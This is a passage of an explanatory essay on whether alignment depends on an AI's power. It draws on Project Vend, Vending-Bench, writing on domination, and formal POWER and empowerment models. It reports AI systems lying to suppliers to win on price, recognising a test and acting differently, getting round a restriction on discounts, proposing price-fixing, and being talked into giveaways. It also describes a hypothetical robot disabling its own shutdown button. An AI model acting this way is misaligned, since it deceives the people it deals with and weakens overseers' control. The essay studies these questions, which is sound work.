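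Some respondents thought the answer depends entirely on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, most AIs will have decent values, and a takeover by one of them may not be so bad. If it is very hard, nearly every capable AI will have goals unlike ours, so learning that one of them took over would tell us little new about its values.

Others disagreed about what a human with unlimited power would want. One participant argued that almost no competent human has the goal of human extinction, whereas an AI with unpredictable goals might well cause it. A second replied that no human has ever been able to do without everybody else. This participant argued that Hitler protected his inner circle while he murdered millions, probably because he needed some people's cooperation to stay in power, and that he might have killed far more if he could have replaced everyone with machines. The first answered that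 people mostly want things from other people, whether love or fear, and that imitations would not satisfy them. The second expected that AI companions would.

If the second participant is right, even the worst dictators have shown only what they would do while they still needed other people. Their conduct, like a clerk's, would then be an incomplete guide to their values because they depended on others.

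### Alignment in every possible situation

Alignment can be a property of the agent alone if we define it as a disposition. Sugar is soluble even in a dry cupboard, because it would dissolve if you put it in water. Likewise, we could call an agent aligned if it would try to do what its principal wants in every possible situation, including when it had enormous power. Under this definition, the clerk in the planning office is misaligned with the traders from the start, because she would close the markets if nobody could stop her. When she becomes ruler, the traders find this out, but her alignment hasn't changed.

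This definition excludes good behaviour that depends on incentives. A shop assistant who is honest only because of the cameras is not aligned with his employer, since one possible situation is a shop without cameras. The definition also settles, in principle, an argument among Davidson's readers. A critic called Claude's niceness a role it plays because of its training and instructions. A defender answered that a role someone plays in every relevant circumstance is simply who they are. By the definition, the defender is right about any system that really does so. But the critic pointed out that users can instruct today's models to play much nastier characters. And even if a model had been nice in every situation so far, those situations would not include ruling the world.

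Acton's claim is harder to accommodate. Suppose a different clerk is genuinely fond of the traders, but ten years of unchecked power would make her indifferent to them. It is unclear whether she is aligned with them now, because nothing is wrong with her present values, but she would eventually act against the traders in at least one possible situation.

Philosophers have met this difficulty with dispositions in general. In *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994), C. B. Martin pointed out that testing a disposition may also remove it. In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis imagines a sorcerer who would harden a fragile glass the moment anybody struck it. The glass is fragile, although it would not break if struck. Similarly, the second clerk is kind, although she would not act kindly as a ruler, because power would destroy her kindness before the traders could benefit from it.

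We could therefore ask what she would do if power left her present values unchanged. She then counts as aligned, but the traders would be unwise to make her their ruler for that reason. Or we could ask what she would do after any changes power made to her values. She then counts as misaligned, which is a more useful warning, but hardly anybody is aligned by this standard. When Bendahan and colleagues gave more power to leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option, four fifths of them later chose a selfish option at least once, although each such choice gained them only one to three dollars.

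Under either version, alignment belongs to the agent, regardless of its power. But "every possible situation" includes many that no clerk will ever face, and only something like Armstrong's hypothetical friendly AI is sure to pass. Ordinary people can satisfy Carlsmith's narrower standard, which considers only the situations an agent will actually meet. Power matters again under that standard, however, because a ruler meets situations that a clerk does not. The first clerk may treat the traders properly in everything that comes across her desk for forty years. If the town makes her its ruler, she will also meet situations in which she would not treat them properly.

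## What does alignment mean for an AI system with limited power?

Many AI systems have jobs about as modest as the clerk's. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first month. Claude, which the staff called Claudius in this role, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees. It was told to make a profit, but it lost money.

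When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It gave employees a 25% discount although they made up almost all of its customers. After one employee questioned this, it announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days. It bought a lot of tungsten cubes and sold them at a loss. For a time it told customers to send their money to an account it had made up. But it refused when employees tried to order sensitive items or asked how to make harmful substances.

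Claudius was plainly a bad shopkeeper. It is less clear whether calling it "misaligned" would add anything.

### Faulty or misaligned?

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) defines misaligned behaviour as behaviour that the designers did not intend and that results from a problem with the system's objectives. Like Christiano, Carlsmith does not count mistakes as misalignment. Misaligned behaviour is typically competent, like an employee stealing from the company, while a faulty system is more like an employee giving a bad presentation. Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous way to tell whether a failure comes from a system's objectives or from something else.

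The made-up account was a mistake of the second kind. The discounts are harder to classify. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it act more like a friend who wants to be nice than like a trader. Claudius had the wrong objectives if it put pleasing customers ahead of profit, but it was incompetent if it was trying to make a profit and could not work out how much the discounts cost.

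One way to find out is to give the system the information it lacked and see whether the behaviour continues. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes a similar test. Claudius ran on newer models, could always see what it had paid for each item, and had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, so incompetence had probably caused much of the trouble.

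Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop more per sale than discounts did. The agents found other ways to be generous when one was restricted, which looks more like a problem with objectives. The evidence is only suggestive, because Anthropic changed many things at once.

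Simulations provide clearer cases of misalignment. Andon Labs, which helped set up Claudius's shop, also runs *Vending-Bench 2*, a test in which a model gets $500 and a year to run an imaginary vending machine. The model is told that only its final bank balance counts. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 ended with $9,235 on average but lied to its suppliers. In one run, it told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00 per soda, when it was actually paying $1.35. The new supplier matched the false price.

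Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This is a practical version of Carlsmith's distinction. Better memory and arithmetic would have helped Claudius stop making mistakes, but they would help a dishonest shopkeeper lie more convincingly. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied its real prices by about 0.79 to produce a believable list of what a previous distributor had supposedly charged. The distinction is useful because we can expect greater ability to make a faulty system safer, but it may make a misaligned system more dangerous, even one that can do little harm today.

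Opus 5.5's lies raised the bank balance, the only goal in its instructions, so it may have been aligned with its operator and misaligned with its suppliers. Carlsmith avoids the question of whom a system is misaligned with by assuming that designers generally do not intend their systems to lie or steal. Lying wasn't necessary for success, since GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance, $15,515, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied.

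Limited power can also matter a great deal to one person. Andon Labs has a shop in San Francisco with an AI manager, which decided in August 2026 to fire a member of staff, according to *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee* (Barmann, 2026). A month later, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026) carried a report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. The manager could take away somebody's job even though it could hardly sell anything. Human managers have this power too, and their staff rely for protection on labour law, the chance of other work and owners who can overrule the manager.

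### The inputs a system will actually meet

Carlsmith's report sets two standards for alignment. A system is fully aligned if it would not behave in misaligned ways on any physically possible input. It is practically aligned if it does not do so on any input it will actually receive. An input is information that arrives through the channels the designers intended, such as a typed request. Tampering with the system's internals does not count as an input, just as a soldier can be loyal even though brain surgery might turn him into a traitor.

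Carlsmith's idea of full alignment is close to alignment in every possible situation, except that it considers only how the system would respond with the abilities it actually has. A fully aligned AI shopkeeper might therefore stop being fully aligned after its developer made it more intelligent. Carlsmith doubts that there is always a definite answer to how a system would respond with unlimited ability, since nobody can say what an omnipotent version of his mother's dog would do.

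Practical alignment also depends on circumstances. Carlsmith notes that a system has it only relative to a set of inputs. Suppose the AI running an office lunchroom's shop is honest except that it would keep any accidental overpayment above $10,000. Nobody there will ever overpay by that much, so the AI is practically aligned. If the owner moves the same software to a wholesaler's accounts department, where overpayments that large can happen, it is no longer practically aligned.

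Whether a system is practically aligned also depends on how many inputs it handles. If it misbehaves on one request in a million, a copy in one shop that handles a thousand requests a year has a 0.1% chance of misbehaving in that year, so it is very probably practically aligned. Copies in ten thousand such shops handle ten million requests a year and will misbehave about ten times, so the same software deployed at that scale is almost certainly not practically aligned.

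Gaining power can make an agent more likely to seek power, because it can change the agent's abilities and circumstances. Carlsmith argues that whether an agent seeks power depends on these together with its objectives. For example, most people will not devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but they would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

Misaligned systems do not always seek power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that should supply electricity to two towns but, in certain storms, supplies only one because of a flaw in its objectives. This could kill people in the other town. But if the AI does not try to gain more control of the grid or resist being switched off, its operators can correct it afterwards. Misalignment without power-seeking is probably the more common kind in systems with limited power.

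Carlsmith thinks practical alignment is what we ultimately care about, but he considers it a red flag if a system would harm its makers in some possible circumstances. To rely on practical alignment, the makers have to predict what the system will encounter and test it on similar inputs. Such testing is becoming harder. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Andon Labs' simulation as a test and remembered reading the paper about it. It suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps, ordered cautiously and came twelfth. It may run a real shop differently from one it believes to be imaginary.

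### How strange can safe motives be?

Practical alignment does not require an AI to think like a person. In his later essay on how human-like safe AI motivations need to be, Carlsmith compares AI systems with programs that recognise images. Someone can alter a picture so that it fools such a program but not a human. The program does not see as we do, but it may still be reliable enough for its job. Similarly, an AI's refusal to deceive people could come from a mix of strange drives and still be reliable enough, provided it refuses in the dangerous situations it actually meets.

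Those situations include ones that people create on purpose. Anthropic's employees spent months looking for words that would make Claudius give things away. One of them persuaded it, without evidence, that a department had voted to name its manager "Big Dawg", and it ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive. People will usually try harder to fool a system that controls more money, so they may soon find a strange weakness in a bank's system that nobody would find in a lunchroom.

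Carlsmith lists four things about an AI's motives that affect whether it goes rogue, meaning that it does things like resisting shutdown or seizing power:

- how satisfied it is with its best option that does not involve going rogue
- how averse it is to the actions that going rogue would require
- how much it wants to avoid the results of a failed attempt
- how much it wants the power it could gain

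The third can account for most of a weak system's safety. A shopkeeper AI that tried to take over a company would almost certainly fail, so even a slight dislike of being caught and retrained might deter it. The safety of a more powerful AI depends more on the other three.

Carlsmith, who announced in the essay that he was about to join Anthropic, takes some comfort that when existing systems misbehave, they mostly seem to pursue goals people can recognise, such as finishing a task, rather than alien ones. He thinks people who treat every bad incident as evidence that alignment is hard should also learn from good conduct. But stranger motives make it harder to predict what a system will do in a new situation, and a system that has them may still be only pretending to be aligned. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to stop AIs that are smarter than people from seeking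 power, and if developers ever have to do so, he wants them to move quickly to a safer arrangement.

### Limit the mind or limit the power?

If good behaviour depends on circumstances, people could change the circumstances instead of the motives. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend roughly this in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They had argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of an AI model. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the email will be used for marketing or fraud, so they would put much of the defence elsewhere, such as in email filters.

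Narayanan and Kapoor also separate a system's intelligence from its power to change the world. Greater intelligence leads to a loss of control only if it turns into power, and they think people can prevent this. Companies can limit an AI's access to what it needs for its task, monitor what it does and install automatic shut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to trust AI systems with important decisions only after the systems have proved reliable in less important ones. For example, if a robot sent to buy paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

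Anthropic's shop fits this view well. Claudius could pay for things only through a person. When it and Seymour Cash agreed to a contract to sell onions in January at a price fixed in advance, an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and Seymour cancelled the plan. Anthropic found that some of the most effective changes were procedures and checklists, not changes to the model's character. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* later talked one of these machines into giving away its entire stock, which was all it could give away.

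However, limiting an AI's power only limits how much harm it can do. A dishonest AI shopkeeper with $500 will still cheat its suppliers, though only out of small sums. Success in minor roles is good evidence that an AI isn't careless like the robot, but weaker evidence that it won't take a treacherous turn, which means behaving well while it is weak and misbehaving once it is strong enough.

People may also hand over power without meaning to. A forum post, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, objects that Narayanan himself foresees chief executives being able to leave most of their big decisions to AI. Such an executive could still legally overrule the AI. But if the AI is usually right and rivals follow theirs without hesitation, overruling it puts the company at a disadvantage, and after some years the executive may no longer know enough to judge its advice. The AI would then have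 most of the power over the company, even though nobody had relaxed any formal limit on it.

The two sides also disagree about how fast AI will have its effects. In slides with the same title as the essay, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will make irrelevant any calculation about what AI cannot do. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth about the labour market in 2035, but thinks AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

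Events since 2025 have given both sides some support. AI's abilities have grown very fast, and in September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower on average than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general ability. So excelling in one field does not quickly make AI competent at every job, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but this does not mean that people will have decades to adjust.

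Narayanan and Kapoor add that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal technology. They prefer resilience, which is society's ability to absorb and repair damage from any source. Resilience is sensible for a shopkeeper AI, whose mistakes people can repair, but it would not help against an agent that could prevent the repairs.

### One shopkeeper or ten thousand?

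A single copy of an AI model may have no more power than a person, but developers can run as many copies as they have computers for. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours. This comes to about 880,000 hours of work, or a hundred years without a break. Together, the agents did something that no person had done, and no single agent needed to be powerful for them to do it.

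Copies of an AI system can sensibly count as one powerful agent if they work towards one goal, but less so if they work for different people. If ten thousand copies each help a different trader compete with the others, their efforts partly cancel out, as those of ten thousand human assistants would.

But the effects of many copies can also add up without the copies working together. Suppose ten thousand town councils each ask a copy of the same model where to put their street markets, and its answers slightly favour ring roads. Each copy has about as much influence as a clerk, and each council is free to ignore it, but markets may still move out of town centres across the whole country. Ten thousand human clerks would hardly ever cause such a shift by accident, because their tastes differ.

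Copies are also poor at checking each other. Suppose a clerk approves one fraudulent request in a hundred, and a supervisor with different weaknesses catches nine out of ten of these mistakes. Then one fraud in a thousand succeeds. If the supervisor is a copy that makes the same mistakes as the clerk, one in a hundred still succeeds. Seymour Cash was a supervisor of this sort. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concluded that the two shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model. A third agent, which only designed and sold merchandise such as T-shirts, was more successful, and Anthropic thinks a clear division of roles helped.

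A trick that works on one copy of a model will often work on others, though not always, because copies receive different instructions and their answers vary partly by chance. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that by that month the company had installed seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, and that AI agents made all the machines' business decisions. If all seven used the same model, a customer who learned how to get free crisps from one would have a good chance of getting them from the other six.

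The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to think and behave, lists ways in which Claude's position differs from a human professional's. One is that Claude deals with enormous numbers of people, which gives it an unusual kind of influence. Another is that all copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. The constitution also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would be best across all of them. Claude is then in effect setting a policy rather than deciding one case at a time, as a human clerk does.

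So nobody can tell how much alignment a model needs by looking at one copy. A human shopkeeper who gives slightly too many discounts harms one shop, while a model with the same tendency harms every shop that uses it. But a single copy can't start more copies of itself unless somebody gives it the means. Claudius couldn't start another 9,999, so its power depended on how many copies Anthropic chose to run and what it let them do.

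### Safety rules that rise with capability

AI companies already demand more safeguards for more capable models. The main developers set out such rules in policies that differ in what triggers them and what follows. These are examples from versions published in 2025:

| Developer | Capability | What the developer then requires |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model could fully replace an entry-level researcher who works remotely for the company | Stronger security, and a written case that identifies the risks from misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them |
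| OpenAI | "High": the model could make existing routes to severe harm easier. "Critical": it could open up new ones | Safeguards before release for "High", and during development as well for "Critical" |
| Google DeepMind | The model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that it might undermine human control | Automatic monitoring of its written reasoning, with further measures once it can reason in ways that monitors cannot follow |

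Companies have since revised these rules. Anthropic's February 2026 version relies more on regular public risk reports. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. It also required reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. These reviews cover the model's circumstances as well as its abilities, since the same model can do more damage once more people use it.

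Many of the safeguards have little to do with the model's own values. Rules about biological weapons, for example, exist mainly because a capable model could give dangerous abilities to a malicious user. These safeguards are even more necessary for a perfectly obedient model than for one that often resists instructions.

In their rules about misaligned goals, developers assume the second of the four claims about alignment and power, that the need for alignment depends on power. They ask for a stronger case when a model could do more damage, even if they have not found that its values are worse. They do not assume the first claim, because they do not have to decide whether "aligned" applies differently to strong and weak models. Google DeepMind also assumes something close to the fourth claim in its rule, since good conduct is less reassuring in a model that can hide what it is doing.

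Developers test each new model afresh, but this need not mean that they also assume the third claim, that power changes values. Unlike a town clerk who is elected mayor, a new model is usually not the old one with more power. It has different weights, and its values may differ for reasons unrelated to power. In Andon Labs' simulations, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its games against rival shopkeepers, while Opus 5.5 considered and rejected such agreements about thirty times.

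Rules of this kind also use capability as a proxy for power, but a very capable model has little power over anybody if it runs on one isolated computer. A mediocre model that advises ten thousand councils could affect more traders than any mayor does, yet it might never reach a capability threshold.

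## Is an agent with good values and overwhelming power aligned?

Suppose the town with the street markets gets a different ruler. Nobody can remove her either, but she is fond of the traders, asks them what they want and leaves the markets where they are. She would do this in every possible situation, so she seems to meet even the strictest standard of alignment. Some of the traders might still prefer that she had only the limited power of a mayor.

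The philosopher Philip Pettit can explain their unease. In *Republicanism* (1997), he holds that one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices that are the other's to make. Interference is arbitrary, roughly, if the person it affects has no control over it. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, retells Pettit's example of a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it pleases. The horse is not free, because it can go where it pleases only as long as the rider is willing. Similarly, the traders keep their markets only as long as the ruler wants them to. This is close to what Bales calls domination.

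Domination can change how people behave even if the master never interferes. *Digital Domination* (2025) gives the example of a slave who does what his master wants because he expects the master to step in if he doesn't. A trader might likewise praise the ruler's singing, even though the ruler has never punished anyone for disliking it. Pettit's informal test is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference.

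### The pets of kind owners

In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied Pettit's account to a friendly superintelligence, meaning an AI far more intelligent than people and well disposed towards them. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky had said in 1970 that, if we were lucky, such machines might keep us as pets. Sparrow replies that we would still be pets even if the machines treated us kindly.

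Sparrow argues that people would be unfree under a superintelligence even if researchers succeeded in aligning it, and even if it asked people what they wanted and listened before acting. Governments listen to their citizens too, but citizens ultimately stay free because they can overthrow a government that stops listening. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. He concludes that if such a machine is a real prospect, people have strong reason to stop the research that might produce it.

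The usual remedy for domination is to reform the institution responsible. An independent central bank, for example, makes decisions that voters cannot reverse, but legislators can change its mandate and occasionally do. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that when domination comes from a gap in ability, there is no such institution to reform. People might have a legal right to overrule a superintelligent AI but be unable to exercise that right in practice.

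### Could domination be worth it?

Luck answers that Sparrow's argument would also give us a reason to hope that God does not exist. A perfectly good God would have our interests at heart and might consult us, but could still interfere in any choice, and nobody could remove God from power. Anyone who would welcome such a God has to reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck rejects the premise that we should want to be as free as possible.

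To support this, Luck imagines that humanity grows decadent with the help of a friendly AI and decides to attack every alien civilization that might threaten its luxury. If the AI cannot act against human interests, humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life, but if it can, it stops them. Luck prefers the second future, even though the AI dominates humanity in it. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that removing all of parents' power to dominate their children would deprive the children of more important things, such as good care and intimacy. Luck accepts that adults are not like children and uses the comparison only to show that domination is sometimes permissible.

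These examples show that domination can do more good than harm. It may still do some harm, and Luck agrees that the humans in the second future are less free. The example of the aliens also shows that an AI can have good values without being aligned. The AI that stops the attack has better values than the humans, but it is not aligned with them in Christiano's sense, because it is trying to prevent what they want.

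Even people who care only about outcomes have a reason to worry about domination. A kind ruler and a patient tyrant may behave the same way for years. If the town has misjudged its ruler, the traders can do nothing when they find out. Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of dominator.

### Giving the power away

Perhaps an agent with really good values would not keep so much power. George Washington gave up command of the American army in 1783, when he might have tried to rule.

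An agent that binds itself stops dominating people only if somebody else can keep it bound. If the ruler promises never to touch the markets, the traders still depend on her will, because she can break her promise. A law does not help either if she alone can repeal it. But if she hands the soldiers and the courts to an elected council, the traders gain a way to stop her. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can listen to the Sirens safely, and he stays tied because they refuse to release him when he begs.

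A superintelligent AI would find it hard to give up its power over people. It could hand over its factories and computers, but if it were clever enough to take them back whenever it liked, people would keep them only with its permission. It would have to give up some of its ability or make people capable enough to resist it.

The AI could also change its own motives so that it could never want to act against people. Sparrow thinks human freedom would require something like this, but he doubts that people could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with this limit would still be an agent. Luck points out that a person can be unable to want to torture a child for fun and still be an agent. If the AI did stop being an agent, Pettit's complaint might no longer apply, because something that isn't an agent, such as a mountain, can block your way but cannot dominate you.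 But if the fixed motives were slightly wrong, neither people nor the AI could correct them.

An AI that gave up its power could not protect the aliens, and it might be unable to stop a worse agent from taking that power. People would also need the AI's goodwill to gain their freedom, much as humans in Mohseni's model can correct a powerful AI only if it cares enough about them to allow it. So good values can end domination only by leading the agent to give up its overwhelming power.

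### How much can you get, whatever you want?

If other people's power matters this much, researchers might try to measure it and judge an AI by its effect on it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They write their measure in capitals, as POWER, to distinguish it from the everyday word. A goal in their model gives every state of the world a value, and an agent's POWER in a state is

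(1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of (best achievable total value − value of the present state)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Subtracting the value of the present state leaves out what the agent already has and cannot change. The factor in front keeps the result on the same scale as the values.

Suppose each pitch in the market is worth something between 0 and 1 to a trader, and every value is equally likely. If only one pitch is ever open to her, her POWER is 1/2, the average value of a pitch. If she can choose between two, she takes the better one, which is worth 2/3 on average, so her POWER is 2/3. With three to choose from, it is 3/4. If she has one pitch of her own and can use a second only every other day, her POWER is about 0.58, provided she is very patient.

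The result depends on which goals are averaged. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal counted is to be shut down, an agent has the most POWER possible once it has been shut down. But they prove that in many environments most goals favour keeping options open, which often includes staying switched on. The theorem applies to agents that pursue their goals perfectly. Turner has since warned that the rewards developers use in training are not the same as the goals a system ends up with.

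### When one agent's gain is another's loss

An agent's POWER also depends on what other agents do. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos, 2021), a project that Turner supervised, extended the definition to several agents. Under this definition, an agent's POWER is the average of the best results it could get for each of its possible goals, with everyone else's strategies held fixed.

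In a simplified penalty kick, the goalkeeper saves the ball if he dives to the side where the striker shoots, and the striker scores otherwise. Whoever succeeds gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each player has only one objective, so POWER involves no averaging. If the striker always shoots left and the goalkeeper always dives left, the goalkeeper's POWER is 1. The striker's is also 1, since he could score by shooting right. Their POWERs add up to 2, although only one of them can succeed. If both pick a side at random, neither can do better than 1/2, and the total falls to 1.

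The penalty is a constant-sum game, meaning that the players' payoffs always add up to the same number. Stavrianos proves that in any such game the players' POWERs add up to at least this number, and to exactly this number at a Nash equilibrium, where each player is playing a best response to the others. The sum can be higher away from equilibrium because players can profit from each other's mistakes. At equilibrium, one player can have more POWER only if the others have less.

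A commenter found this obvious. Turner replied that he had expected the total to be constant even when people play badly, and was surprised to be wrong.

Players with the same goal can gain POWER without taking it from each other. Suppose two friends want to meet, and each gets 2 if they meet at a good café, 1 if they meet at a bad one and 0 if they miss each other. If both go to the good café, each has a POWER of 2. Stavrianos suspected, but did not prove, that total POWER is as high as it could be when everyone has identical rewards. This cannot hold at every equilibrium. If both friends go to the bad café, neither can do better alone, so poor coordination leaves their total POWER at 2 instead of 4.

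Most people's goals are neither identical nor opposed, and Stavrianos did not say how to measure the cases in between. A later post on the same project proposed a score: the best total the players can reach together minus the total if each separately got their best outcome. The score is 0 for the friends and −1 for the penalty. The post left open how this score relates to competition for power. The theory also leaves out moves made in sequence and the advantage of committing yourself first, for example by tearing off your steering wheel in a game of chicken.

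### Two agents on nine squares

Computer experiments in 2022 examined intermediate cases. A simulated human and a simulated AI each moved around a three-by-three grid, which gives 81 joint positions. Each goal gave every joint position a random value between 0 and 1. For each goal, the human first learned how best to move while the AI moved at random, which represents a world without advanced AI. The researchers then held the human's habits fixed while the AI learned the best response to them, because they assumed that a powerful AI would learn much faster than people do. Finally, they calculated both agents' POWER in every position.

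When the two always had the same goal, they also had the same POWER everywhere. The human had slightly more POWER when the AI was in the centre and the human was in a corner (0.921) than when their positions were reversed (0.914). The AI could make better use of the freedom to move, and it would use it for the human's ends.

When the two agents had unrelated goals, what was good for one tended to be bad for the other. The correlation between their POWERs was about −0.5, even though they could share a square and could not block each other. The researchers called this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". They then mixed the two cases and found that the correlation between the goals had to reach about 0.2 before the correlation between the POWERs rose to zero.

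The researchers acknowledged several limits:

- The figure of 0.2 depends on how they mixed the two cases.
- The human never adapts to the AI, which is realistic at most in the long run.
- The AI knows exactly how the human will behave. The model therefore cannot show whether two agents with the same goal might fight because neither was sure of the other.
- A correlation between goals is a poor measure of alignment in the real world. Two goals can agree almost everywhere while the AI's favourite outcome is the human's worst.

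The result also depends on what the goals are about. Every goal in the experiment concerns where both agents stand, so every move the AI makes affects the human. If the human cared only about its own square, an AI that could not block it would not affect the human's POWER. The experiment therefore shows that agents with unrelated goals can end up in competition if they care about the same parts of the world, but not that any two agents with different goals will.

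### Does switching it on leave people worse off?

Turner has also proposed a test called non-obstruction. An AI is non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals people might have if, for every goal in the set, switching the AI on would leave people at least as able to reach that goal as leaving it off would.

Suppose a town can build a market or a car park on a vacant lot by itself, but needs an AI to make a garden there. One AI always makes a garden, and another makes whatever the town asks for. The table shows 1 if the town can get what it wants and 0 if it cannot.

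| What the town wants | No AI | AI that always makes a garden | AI that makes what the town asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Car park | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Garden | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |

If the town wants a garden, both AIs give it what it wants. But the first AI obstructs the town if the town changes its mind or if the AI's makers misjudged what the town wanted. Turner thinks people cannot say exactly what they want, so they should prefer an AI that serves many goals they might have to one that serves a single best guess. He therefore regards non-obstruction as a weak form of alignment with many possible goals. By this test, an AI dictator that perfectly served the values people had when they built it would still obstruct most of their possible goals.

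Whether an AI passes the test depends on how capable the people around it are. Turner notes that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer might do little harm to people who were far more intelligent than it. The same AI, with the same goal, would then pass among them but fail among us.

The test depends on results rather than intentions, so it can give odd verdicts when the two differ. A kindly AI fails if switching it on sets off a nuclear war through a freak chain of events, and an AI that kills everyone passes if another AI was about to do so anyway. Somebody also has to choose which goals the test covers, since an AI that prevents torture obstructs torturers. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyse non-obstruction together with a related requirement that an AI follow shutdown instructions. They prove that their version of the shutdown requirement preserves human autonomy and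 prevents harm to the user.

### An AI whose goal is human power

Developers could make people's power an AI's goal, instead of testing the AI for its effect on that power. Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose this in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. For each goal a person might have, their AI estimates the probability that the person would reach it, allowing for human mistakes. It doesn't guess which goals the person actually has. It squares the probabilities, adds them up and takes the base-2 logarithm, which gives the person's power in bits.

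Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, can reach any given outcome with a probability of 1/2. The squares of these four probabilities add up to 1, so this person has 0 bits. Squaring gives more weight to outcomes people can rely on.

To combine people's power, the AI adds up 2^(−bits) for everyone and tries to keep the sum low. If two traders can each choose between two pitches, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one of them loses her choice, her term rises to 1, and the sum stays above 1 however many pitches the other gains. The AI therefore cannot justify taking away one person's last choice by giving more options to someone who already had a choice.

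Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated world where a locked door stood between a human and the square the human wanted to reach. The robot did not know which square this was, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The method can therefore work in a very small world with one person. The test provides little evidence that it would work in a large one, where the AI would have to predict how millions of people behave.

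A later version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), proves several results about simple situations. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, the robot asks for confirmation once before obeying. With a small discount for delay, this raises the person's chance of getting what they want from 0.89 to 0.96. The robot also commits itself to a plan when it can, because people plan better if they know what it will do. But it commits to the plan it would have chosen anyway. That plan may include a promise to obey certain commands, but the robot decides which promises to make.

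More troubling, the robot usually lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It may even disable the pause button if it considers its help very valuable or expects people to press the button too often. An AI that cares only about human power would then dominate people in Pettit's sense. They could reach more of their goals than before but could not get rid of it.

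The robot might also gain more power than the people it serves, or let them hold false beliefs about one another when this helped them reach their goals. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether these effects are bad, since the robot would cause them only when doing so increased human power by the chosen measure. To reduce the danger of a faulty measure, they have the robot favour high-scoring actions without always taking the highest-scoring one. They also call for independent researchers to look for ways the approach could fail.

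It matters a great deal whose power the AI tries to increase. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained simulated assistants to increase one user's influence over what happened in a small world shared with a bystander. The assistants were not trained to harm the bystander, but they reduced the bystander's influence in 27 to 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions, compared with an assistant that acted at random. An office assistant that books every good meeting room for the manager would similarly reduce the rest of the team's influence. In the study, more capable assistants did not always do more harm, and how often the bystander lost influence varied greatly with the assistant's objective.

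### Is preserving people's power the same as alignment?

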